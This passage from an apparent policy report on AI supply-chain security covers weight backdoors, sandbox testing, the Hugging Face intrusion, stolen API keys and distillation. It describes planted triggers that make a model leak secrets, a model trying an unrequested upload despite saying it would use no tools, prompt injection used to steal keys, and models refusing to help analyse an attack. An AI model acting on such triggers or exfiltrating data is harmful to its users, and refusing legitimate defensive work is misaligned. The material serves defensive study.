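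The NSA and its partner agencies therefore advise organisations to inspect a new model in a secure development zone, a separate part of the network, before running it in their normal environment. The zone should contain no real data or working passwords, and its firewall should block outbound connections and log every attempt.

An incident in autumn 2026 shows the value of that firewall. Asked to write a detection rule for security software, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). The AI company Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which blocked the connection. The security firm Check Point replayed the moment 64 times and got varied destinations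 (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026), which seems to fit a confused model better than a secret channel to one address. Cohere didn't need to settle that question to be safe, because the sandbox would have blocked the connection in either case.

Companies often have to do more testing than they expect. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's criteria for testing suited to published weights, and most met none.

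Finally, the company should keep a record of each release it accepts. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a hash and an archived copy of each release, and being able to quickly restore the last version that worked properly. TechRadar's *Five questions to test*, an opinion piece by the head of an AI company, also recommends recording the approved configuration and every later change, including fine-tuning and safety filters. Companies seldom keep such records for models they download. Without them, a company that hears about a tampered release can't tell whether it is running that release.

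| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, or a hash from a trusted source | Changes made after the publisher approved the file | Anything wrong with the model when the publisher approved it |
| Safe format and code scan | Programs that run when someone opens the file | Behaviour stored in the weights |
| Testing in isolation | Frequent misbehaviour and attempts to reach the network | Behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody tested |
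| Version record, with repeated hash checks | Later changes, and use of a release that turns out to be bad | Flaws that nobody has discovered yet |

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Several research teams planted backdoors in published models in 2026 to see how hard it was.

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes altering a small Qwen model and running it through Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's passwords and keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe studied newer models with a built-in memory for recalling what they learned, and planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In a separate test,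 they confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

These attacks can also be cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, spent about an hour and less than $100 getting a model to write code that would let attackers take over a computer. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with an obscure trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A company that ran a million prompts of random words, each containing 100 such sequences, would have about a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the trigger. ProjectDiscovery says "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like the one it built.

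Microsoft's research is more encouraging. In February the company announced a scanner for hidden backdoors in published models, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* (2026). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how a very small, concentrated edit can plant hidden behaviour in a capable model, and how frontier AI agents can spot the abnormal weights. But this doesn't show that the agents would also find behaviour that fine-tuning had spread across the whole model.

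All of these backdoors were demonstrations, and most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Attackers have already put harmful code in model files, so a company with little time should deal with that first. But the studies show that an ordinary criminal could create a backdoor, so it would be unwise to wait for a confirmed case.

A signature would expose any of these changes made to a signed release after publication. It won't help a company that downloads a modified copy on purpose, because the copy's hash will always differ from the original's. ProjectDiscovery says the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them is to get an abliterated model, one that no longer refuses requests. Others want a compressed or specialised version. It is safer to download the signed original and make the changes in-house. A company that can't do this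 has to trust whoever made the modified version, and should find out who that was.

The company can also limit what a backdoor could do. A model that summarises documents needs no internet access, and a coding tool can work without the passwords to live systems. These limits work even if nobody finds the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that, after deployment, companies use controls they can update quickly, such as input and output filters, because publishers may be slow to retrain and reissue a model.

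### What a distributor can do

A model-sharing site can prevent some problems that its users can only discover afterwards. It can confirm that an account belongs to the developer it is named after, which users have no good way to check from a familiar logo. It can also require strong authentication before anyone changes a popular model, and refuse names that imitate well-known ones.

The site can also scan each upload once so that thousands of users don't have to do it separately. Automated scanning is feasible even on a very large site. If a thorough scan took an hour, 2 million models would take 2 million machine-hours, or about 83 days on 1,000 machines. Experts can't review every model, so a distributor has to choose which ones to check most closely. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft checks the best-known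 models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, and it acknowledges that no scan can detect everything. Giving priority to the best-known models is reasonable as long as users can see which models had the full check. Otherwise they may assume that all of them did.

When a distributor discovers a harmful file, it can stop further downloads, but the copies people already have will keep working, so it has to warn those people. It can write to users who downloaded the file while logged in, but it may have no way to reach anyone else. For them, the site can replace the file with a public notice that gives the file's hash and the reason for the withdrawal. If the site deletes the page instead, a company using the file may never learn of the problem. With the notice, a company that has kept a list of the hashes of its files can check within minutes whether it is affected.

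Distributors should let users choose a fixed version of a model, and users should choose one. Software that always fetches the latest version will install a tampered update as readily as a genuine one.

Official guidance tends to group distributors with other companies that handle models. One exception is a 2024 report from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, on reducing risks from published models. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* explains that the report gives guidance for those who build, host, adapt and serve these models. A drafter can do the same and assign the distributor the duties that only it can carry out: verifying publishers, scanning uploads, withdrawing harmful files and warning users.

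### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Several days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running in an internal test with lowered safety requirements. Hugging Face confirmed that it lost some internal datasets and credentials. The confirmed losses included no model weights, and the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

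The credentials were probably the more serious loss, depending on what they gave access to. If a stolen key lets its holder change files, the thief can replace a model that thousands of companies download. The disclosure contains no sign that this happened.

Finding no evidence of tampering doesn't prove that nobody tampered. A site can get much closer to proof by keeping the hashes of all public files on a separate system that an intruder in the main network can't change, then recomputing the hashes after a break-in and looking for differences. Publishers' signatures add protection that doesn't depend on the site, provided that publishers keep their private keys elsewhere. If the site signs files on their behalf, an intruder who gets into the signing system can give a tampered model a valid signature.

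Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack, but the leading American models refused because of their safeguards. It turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights. According to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, Hugging Face ran the model locally on private logs of 17,000 attack events, so no credentials or attacker data had to leave its systems.

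A site like Hugging Face should give the most protection to anything that lets someone change public files, including publishers' accounts, administrator accounts and any signing keys. Private files still need to be kept confidential, and after a break-in, the customers who store them there need separate assurance that nobody has copied them.

In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine still described NVIDIA's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face as expected. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so once it owns the site, some customers will be storing unreleased weights with a competitor. Customers should ask whether NVIDIA's staff will have access to private files, who approves that access, and whether a customer can see a record of it. They could also encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key, but the site could not then scan the files or run the model.

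Users of public models have a different interest in the sale, because they need the site to apply the same rules on scanning, withdrawal and warnings to NVIDIA's models as to everyone else's. Outsiders could check this if the site published its rules and a notice of each withdrawal.

### When fine-tuned weights need secrecy

A company that fine-tunes a published model on private data may have to keep the new weights confidential. The NSA and its partners note that weights can represent "potentially sensitive training data". In a later information sheet on AI supply chains, summarised by TechInformed, the NSA lists several ways attackers can expose such data. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce passages from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. If a hospital trained a model on the notes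 of cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was included could reveal their diagnosis.

How closely a company needs to guard a fine-tuned model depends on the data used to train it. A company that fine-tunes a model on public questions and answers has added little that a thief couldn't reproduce, but a manufacturer that uses its engineering reports may have put trade secrets into the weights. Cooley warns that some licences require companies to make modified versions available on the same open terms, so the manufacturer should read the original model's licence before it starts.

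When a hospital fine-tunes a published model on clinical notes, the public original needs only integrity checks. The hospital also needs to check the fine-tuned weights against a new hash, keep them in encrypted, isolated storage, and limit access to a short list of people.

The secret part may be much smaller than the model. Many companies fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged original. If the hospital's model has 70 billion weights and its adapter has 200 million, the model takes up 140 gigabytes and the adapter 0.4. At 200,000 bytes a second, the output limit in the earlier busy-host example, copying out the whole model would take about eight days, but copying out the adapter would take only 33 minutes. Limiting outbound data therefore does little to protect an adapter, and the hospital has to rely on controlling who can read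 the file. If it has merged the adapter into the full model, the merged copy is just as sensitive, because a thief can subtract the public weights to recover the changes.

Even if the file is protected, the model may also repeat patient notes to anyone who asks the right question. The hospital can test for this before deployment by keeping some notes out of training, then giving the model the opening lines of those notes and of notes it did train on. If the model completes the training notes much more accurately, it has memorised some of them. The comparison is needed because clinical notes are full of stock phrases that a model could guess without having seen a particular patient's record.

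A good result reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since an attacker may find better prompts than the hospital did. Someone who steals the weights can also keep trying on a private machine, with no limit on attempts and no log for the hospital to read. The hospital can reduce both risks at the start by removing names, dates and other identifying details from the notes, and by leaving out records the model doesn't need.

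## Using a model without holding its weights

A company that only sends requests to someone else's model has no weights to protect, and the joint guidance from the NSA and its partners doesn't cover it. Such a company can keep a promise to secure the weights it holds without doing anything, but it can't keep a promise to secure the weights of every model it uses, because those weights are on machines it can't inspect, run by people it doesn't employ.

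A company's promise to protect weights it doesn't hold can still do harm, because a customer or regulator who reads it may assume that the company has dealt with AI security. Meanwhile, the company spends its time on questionnaires about encrypting those weights instead of protecting its model access, which criminals steal and sell.

### The trade in stolen access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, says criminals want API keys because they can sell them or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties,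 media and think tanks. Anthropic says the keys in the ShinyHunters cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Many owners expose their keys by accident, in public code, websites or phone apps. One ShinyHunters operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and passwords, so attackers may well find a key that a programmer leaves in an app.

### What to secure first

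An API-only user controls six things that matter here, and a sensible order for dealing with them is as follows.

| Order | What the company controls | First step | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access keys | Give each application its own key, with a spending limit, and keep keys out of code | The provider bills for more calls than the company's software recorded |
| 2 | Who may use the access | List every person and contractor with access, and ban sharing and resale | Someone who has left still has a working account, or nobody can say whose account it is |
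| 3 | Logs | Record each call by application and user | The company can't tell what a thief did with its key |
| 4 | AI agents' permissions | Allow only what the task requires | An agent opens files or contacts services that have nothing to do with its task |
| 5 | Data sent to the model | Decide which data may leave, and which sellers may receive it | Passwords or unnecessary customer details turn up in requests |
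| 6 | Reporting | Agree on a contact at the provider, and on who can cancel a key at night | The provider or a journalist discovers the misuse first |

Access keys are the first priority because anyone can use a stolen one from anywhere, and cancelling an exposed key stops the loss immediately. Logs only record the loss, though there is a case for starting with them because a company can't reconstruct them later.

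Watching the bill for a sudden jump won't catch every thief. The hacker who attacked the European parties wrote software that rotated among stolen keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The provider sees every call but doesn't know which ones the customer meant to send, so the customer has to compare the bill with its own records. If its software recorded 40,000 calls in a day and the provider billed for 52,000, the customer needs to find out where the other 12,000 came from.

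AI agents are models that can take actions, such as opening files or running commands. An attacker can hijack one by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The vendor could have limited the damage by keeping those keys out of a system that read text from outsiders.

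The company also needs to know where its data goes. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' Claude credentials. It also reports that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Those requests contained working passwords and internal company documents.

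Buying only from the developer or an authorised seller avoids fake resellers, but it doesn't protect against a developer that secretly forwards requests. A contract can require the supplier to name every company that receives the data, but a dishonest supplier may ignore it. It is therefore safer to keep passwords and unnecessary personal details out of requests.

### A restricted model reached through a contractor

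In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had described as too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026), and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity purposes. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Next Web reports that the group collects information about unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration.

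The outsiders could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers. The reports describe people using the model but don't suggest that anyone copied its weights, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment. The contractor could therefore have kept a pledge to secure model weights and still let outsiders use the model.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes Anthropic's early-access programme as relying on "secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls". The security of such a programme is limited by the least careful company in it. Credentials that worked only on the contractor's machines would have made this break-in harder, and a daily check of who had used the model might have exposed it. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which may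 mean it first heard of the problem from Bloomberg.

The criminal who stole keys from AI vendors also had a stated goal of reaching a restricted, pre-release version of Claude. He tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and according to Anthropic, all of them failed.

### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. A company sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to produce similar text. The student has its own weights, which may be far fewer than the teacher's. Only ordinary answers leave the teacher's servers, so encrypting the weights or locking them in a vault doesn't prevent distillation. A limit on outgoing data doesn't help much either, because it has to let answers through.

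Distillation originally meant only training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each possible output, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Developers don't reveal enough through their APIs for that, so companies now train on the text alone. They particularly want the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide or summarise for this reason.

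Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. It may still breach a contract. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Some campaigns also involved fraud, with fake identities and stolen payment cards.

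Anthropic published its first figures of the year in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It also described a campaign by Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare reported on, and gave larger numbers in its September report. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign against its own models. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

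| Source of the claim | Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| Anthropic's letter, in Lawfare | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
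| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| OpenAI, in IBTimes UK | Individuals linked to Moonshot, for the core of the campaign | From July | Not given | More than 15,000 users in all |

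The two Alibaba campaigns overlap in time, so adding them together would probably count some exchanges twice.

### How far to believe the figures

Lambert accepted the February numbers but doubted that they mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is substantial, since his own team had used 20 billion for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. Even so, he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' later stages of training. One reason is that much of the progress in leading models now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's.

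The September figures weaken part of Lambert's argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total, and at the exchange lengths Lambert uses, Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the exchanges may have been shorter, and the number of tokens a company collects doesn't measure how much its model learned. Lambert points out that training a model on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes it worse.

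The figures come from the developers' own records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs or account records to confirm such allegations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the American claims about Kimi K3.

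Three US agencies have since backed the developers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

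Reuters provides better independent evidence. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese firms and universities widely use American models' answers as training data. The review doesn't confirm the number of exchanges or the use of fake accounts. Large campaigns very probably took place, but it is still unclear how much they improved the resulting models.

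### Resellers and large account holders

A company that distils a closed model on this scale needs many accounts, and resellers can supply them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which would look like an ordinary person's use. The developer has to work out that the accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods, while the reseller that supplied them should already know who its customer is.

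A reseller therefore has more to do than an ordinary API-only user:

- It should have the developer's permission to resell, and should find out who controls each large customer. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner.
- It should be able to trace each request to a customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some services combining several providers' models automatically obscure this information.
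- It should look for the signs that the agencies recommend developers monitor, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.
- It should not sell records of customers' exchanges or keep them without consent. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations that intermediaries had logged and sold.

If only some resellers do this, distillers will move to the others. Something similar may have happened between developers. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, and IBTimes UK reports anonymous, unverified claims that the safeguards drove Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models.

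Large account holders can cause the same problem without selling anything. The three agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A university or outsourcing firm with thousands of subscriptions can check that each one belongs to a real person and ask teams with unusually heavy use what they are doing. It should also check the developer's terms before training even a small model on a closed model's answers.

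### What the bank should promise instead

The bank from the earlier examples uses a closed model in its customer-service software. It doesn't resell access, but it lets the public type into a chat window. If the software passes every question to the model, anyone can use the model at the bank's expense or collect its answers in bulk. The bank can reduce this risk by restricting the software to banking questions and limiting how many messages each customer can send.

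A bank may also have access to a model that the public can't use. Goldman Sachs was among the companies that received Mythos, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The bank should approve each contractor's access to such a model individually and check the access list every day, since a single borrowed login could lead to unauthorized access like that in April.

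In place of a pledge to secure model weights, the bank should accept these duties:

1. Keep access keys secret, and cancel an exposed key immediately.
2. Give access only to named people and applications, including at contractors, and don't share or resell it.
3. Limit what AI agents can read and do.
4. Send only the data that a task needs, and only through the developer or an authorised seller.
5. Follow the developer's rules on using its model's answers to train other models.
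6. Keep logs, compare them with the provider's bill, and report suspected misuse promptly.

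## Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

The bank can keep its six promises because it controls everything they cover. A developer's closed model is a harder case because usable copies may be on the developer's own machines, on two cloud platforms and in a customer's building, and a thief needs only one. Somebody has to decide which company guards each copy and which is responsible for the loss if one of them fails.

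When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which scholars call the problem of "many hands". *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services have made this problem worse because the contributors are now separate companies, each controlling one part of the system. It warns that placing a duty on the wrong company can defeat the duty's purpose. The paper is about the outcomes AI systems produce, not stolen weights, but the warning applies to both.

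A drafter could choose among five rules.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duty | Every company that signs | The 2023 White House pledge |
| Developer only | The company that trained the model | The laws of California, New York and Illinois |
| Holder | Every company with a usable copy that is not public | Proposals to regulate cloud companies |
| Cheapest avoider | The company that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost | An economic theory of accident law |
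| Flow-down | The developer, which passes duties on by contract | In effect, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act |

### Equal duty

The White House asked sixteen companies for essentially the same promise, and this approach has more merit than its critics allow. The White House can ask a company to sign without first finding out what it stores. A company cannot avoid the promise by calling itself something other than a developer, and one that later decides to train its first frontier model has already made it.

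Broad wording can also cover companies that the drafter didn't have in mind. The pledge's wording seems to concern a signatory's own weights, but Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interpret it as recognising that compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI, may need stronger security.

An unnecessary promise can mislead, even if it takes a company no effort to keep. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act on similar grounds, because it could have made a company that merely used an AI service responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model. They feared that companies unable to give such an assurance would pretend to give it. An API-only user that has promised to secure weights faces the same temptation.

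The level of the duty is a bigger problem. Sixteen companies will sign only what the least prepared of them can accept, and wording mild enough for a business-software firm is far too weak for a platform that hosts another company's frontier model. A clause that takes effect when a company is about to receive or create its first copy of non-public model weights would cover the new developer too, so preparing for the future does not require treating all companies equally. Such a clause would also fit the advice of Wang and colleagues to tailor commitments to roles.

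### Developer only

California, New York and Illinois require only large frontier developers to secure model weights. This is sensible because the developer has tested the model and knows what a thief could do with it, earns the most from keeping it secret, and chose which other companies would receive a copy. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise. This approach also leaves regulators with few companies to monitor and spares small firms compliance costs.

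ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, starts from a similar position. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* compares the company behind a model to a car manufacturer and makes it responsible for securing its data centres, APIs and algorithms. The comparison works less well when the developer rents its data centre. ISACA also uses the cloud industry's usual division of labour, under which the cloud company broadly secures the buildings and machines and the customer secures what it puts on them, so even on this view the developer often shares responsibility for security.

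*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The rule's weakness is that the company with the knowledge may not be the one with the control. When weights are on a cloud platform, the developer created the dangerous model and understands it best, but the platform has most of the control and much of the capacity to prevent a theft.

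The same paper observes that companies tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. A platform may therefore not know how dangerous a model is, and the developer may not know how well the platform secures it.

A developer facing a fine will probably choose its hosts carefully, as supporters of the rule can answer, but careful choice is little help if one of the platform's administrators copies the model weights. If the platform has no legal duty of its own, it mainly risks a lawsuit and the loss of a customer.

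### Holder

Under the holder rule, a company with a usable, non-public copy of a model's weights has to guard that copy, whether or not the company trained the model.

Heim and colleagues describe compute providers as custodians of other companies' AI secrets and argue that they should have legal obligations. Governments could require providers to take security precautions, as the United States already does for data centres that handle health records or defence data. They could enforce this by requiring providers to register, much as an American firm needs a charter before it can accept federally insured deposits. Heim and colleagues want these duties to complement the AI company's own, since a provider's defences can fail if the customer is careless.

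Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, although they add that their proposals could help there as well. Rules against weight theft should cover these services, because they also run on copies of the weights.

One reason to cover every holder is that the chance of theft rises with the number of sites holding the weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer keeps its closed model on its own machines and at three hosts, and each of the four sites has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in any year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of no theft in a year is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 3.9 per cent.

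| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| The developer cuts the chance at its own site to 0.1% | 3.1% |
| One host deletes its copy | 3.0% |
| The three hosts cut theirs to 0.1%, but the developer does nothing | 1.3% |
| All four sites cut theirs to 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Every API-only user improves its security | 3.9% |

A law that made the developer's own site ten times safer would remove only about a fifth of the risk. Deleting a single copy of the weights would remove slightly more. Better security at companies that only use the API would not reduce the risk, because they don't hold the weights.

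Nobody knows the real yearly chance of theft at any of these companies, and it surely differs between them. The result also depends on the assumptions that every copy is complete and equally useful, that one theft is as bad as four, and that thieves don't react. If everyone the developer keeps out then tries the hosts and does equally well there, the developer's spending only moves the theft, and the total chance of theft returns to about 3.9 per cent.

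Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Cobbe and colleagues describe how a fault in one company's technology spreads to everyone who depends on it, and how a single cloud company can appear at several points in the same chain. Two of the three hosts in the example might rent their machines from the same cloud company.

Suppose instead that half of each site's 1 per cent comes from a possible flaw in software that all four use, and that this flaw would expose every copy at once. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2.5 per cent, which is lower than before because some thefts that would have happened separately now happen together. But if all four sites make their own defences ten times better, the chance falls only to about 0.7 per cent, and most of that comes from the shared flaw, which those defences do not address. Shared staff have a similar effect. If a contractor has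 administrator rights at two hosts and uses the same password for both, a thief who steals it can get into both.

The example also shows a gap in the holder rule. Each company is responsible for its own copy, but none is responsible for the total number of copies. Only the developer can decide that three copies are enough instead of four.

Regulators would also need to know who holds the weights, and outsiders have little information about this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of relationships between AI organisations as relatively underdeveloped. The developer should be able to fill that gap with the register of weight locations that the EU's code of practice requires, which would show a regulator whom to contact.

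### Cheapest avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi named this rule and developed its theory. As the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains, he argued in *The Costs of Accidents* that in some situations the party able to prevent or remedy a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes his proposal as a form of strict liability, under which that party pays without proof that it was careless. He aimed to minimise the total cost of accidents and the measures that avoid them, of spreading the resulting losses, and of running the legal system.

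The rule's great merit is that it applies regardless of what companies call themselves. It can also give different tasks to different companies. Heim and colleagues note that AI companies that share a compute provider all benefit from its investment in security. If a secure vault cost a platform $3 million a year and held the models of ten developers, each developer's share would be $300,000, compared with $3 million for a vault of its own. In that case, the platform is the cheapest avoider of a break-in. The developer is the cheapest avoider of excess copies, and an API-only user is the cheapest avoider of a leaked access key.

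Holding the cheapest avoider liable, meaning the party that could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, causes problems when nobody knows in advance who that is. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, considers accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither knows what precautions would cost the other, neither can predict which of them a court will hold liable. Precautions by one make both less likely to have to pay, so each gets only part of the benefit of its own spending, and both spend too little.

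Suppose a theft would cost $100 million, and either the host or the developer could reduce its probability by one percentage point for $700,000. The reduction is worth $1 million. But if each company thinks it has an even chance of getting the blame, the measure is worth only $500,000 to each of them, so neither pays for it. Hosts and developers are likely to have this problem because both keep the details of their security confidential.

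Companies in the supply chain can avoid most disputes over responsibility by dividing the security tasks before anything goes wrong. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends "exactly one accountable party per activity". A court would then only have to determine which company was assigned the task that failed.

Liability also works poorly when the loss far exceeds the company's assets. A host with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the theft does $50 million of damage or $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prepare for the worse case. The people harmed may also never be able to trace an attack to a stolen model. For the most dangerous weights, requiring certain controls beforehand is therefore better than relying on liability after a theft.

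### Flow-down

Under the flow-down rule, the developer is accountable to the public for its weights wherever they are, and uses contracts to make each host help secure them. This gives outsiders one company to question. The developer can require more of a platform that serves its best model than of one that stores an old version, and a contract can bind a host in a country with no law specific to model weights. Anthropic's former policy followed a version of this rule by applying one security standard to the weights even on a partner's machines.

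European data-protection law has a similar structure. A "controller" decides how an organisation uses personal data and carries most of the responsibility, while a "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions and has lighter duties. Cobbe and colleagues think this fits AI services badly. The large providers write non-negotiable contracts in which they call themselves processors, even where they use customers' data for their own purposes and are probably controllers. The EU's highest court looks at what a company actually does, whatever the contract calls it, but this matters only once somebody sues or a regulator investigates.

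Another weakness is that a company can often see only one or two steps along its own supply chain, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". A developer may know its host well without knowing who owns the host's data centre or who repairs the machines. Fireworks's October intruder came in through an outside cloud provider, which would have been two steps away from the companies whose custom models Fireworks ran. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring its host to name every company with access to the machines and to bind those companies to the same terms.

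CoSAI warns that separate contracts with model, cloud and software suppliers leave blind spots, and that handovers fail when nobody oversees the whole system. After an incident, the companies tend to blame each other. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility, the cloud platform for isolating customers from one another, and the application's builder for the filters that should have stopped the attack. The company using the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data it could reach.

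Responsibility for weights is harder to assign under CoSAI's scheme. In its main table, the model provider is accountable for the model's safety and security systems, and the cloud platform is accountable for the computing infrastructure. If one of the platform's administrators steals the weights, either entry could apply. CoSAI separately describes the duties of whoever serves the model, a role that has no column in the table. Those duties include running the model in an isolated or confidential environment, checking that nobody has altered it, and testing the defences with simulated attacks. Two companies that adopt the framework should therefore add a row for protecting the weights and make one of them accountable for it.

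### Hosts that cannot see the model or cannot defend it

Some hosts rent out machines without knowing what runs on them. According to Heim and colleagues, a compute provider can probably tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the customer is using. It can't check finer details, such as the data used in training, without access to the customer's code and data. So it may not know that a customer is running a closed frontier model.

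Under the holder rule, this host's obligations depend on whether its staff could read the weights. If confidential computing prevents this, the host has no usable copy and only has to protect the building and the hardware. Otherwise, it has a usable copy, even if no one has looked at the weights.

Under the cheapest-avoider rule, the customer would tell the host that it is storing model weights, because the customer can do so in one sentence and the host could otherwise find out only through an intrusive search. A developer that may not want to reveal where its weights are can state the security level it needs without naming the model. The developer-only rule leaves the host uninformed unless the developer chooses to tell it, and equal duty requires the host to promise to protect weights without knowing whether it holds any.

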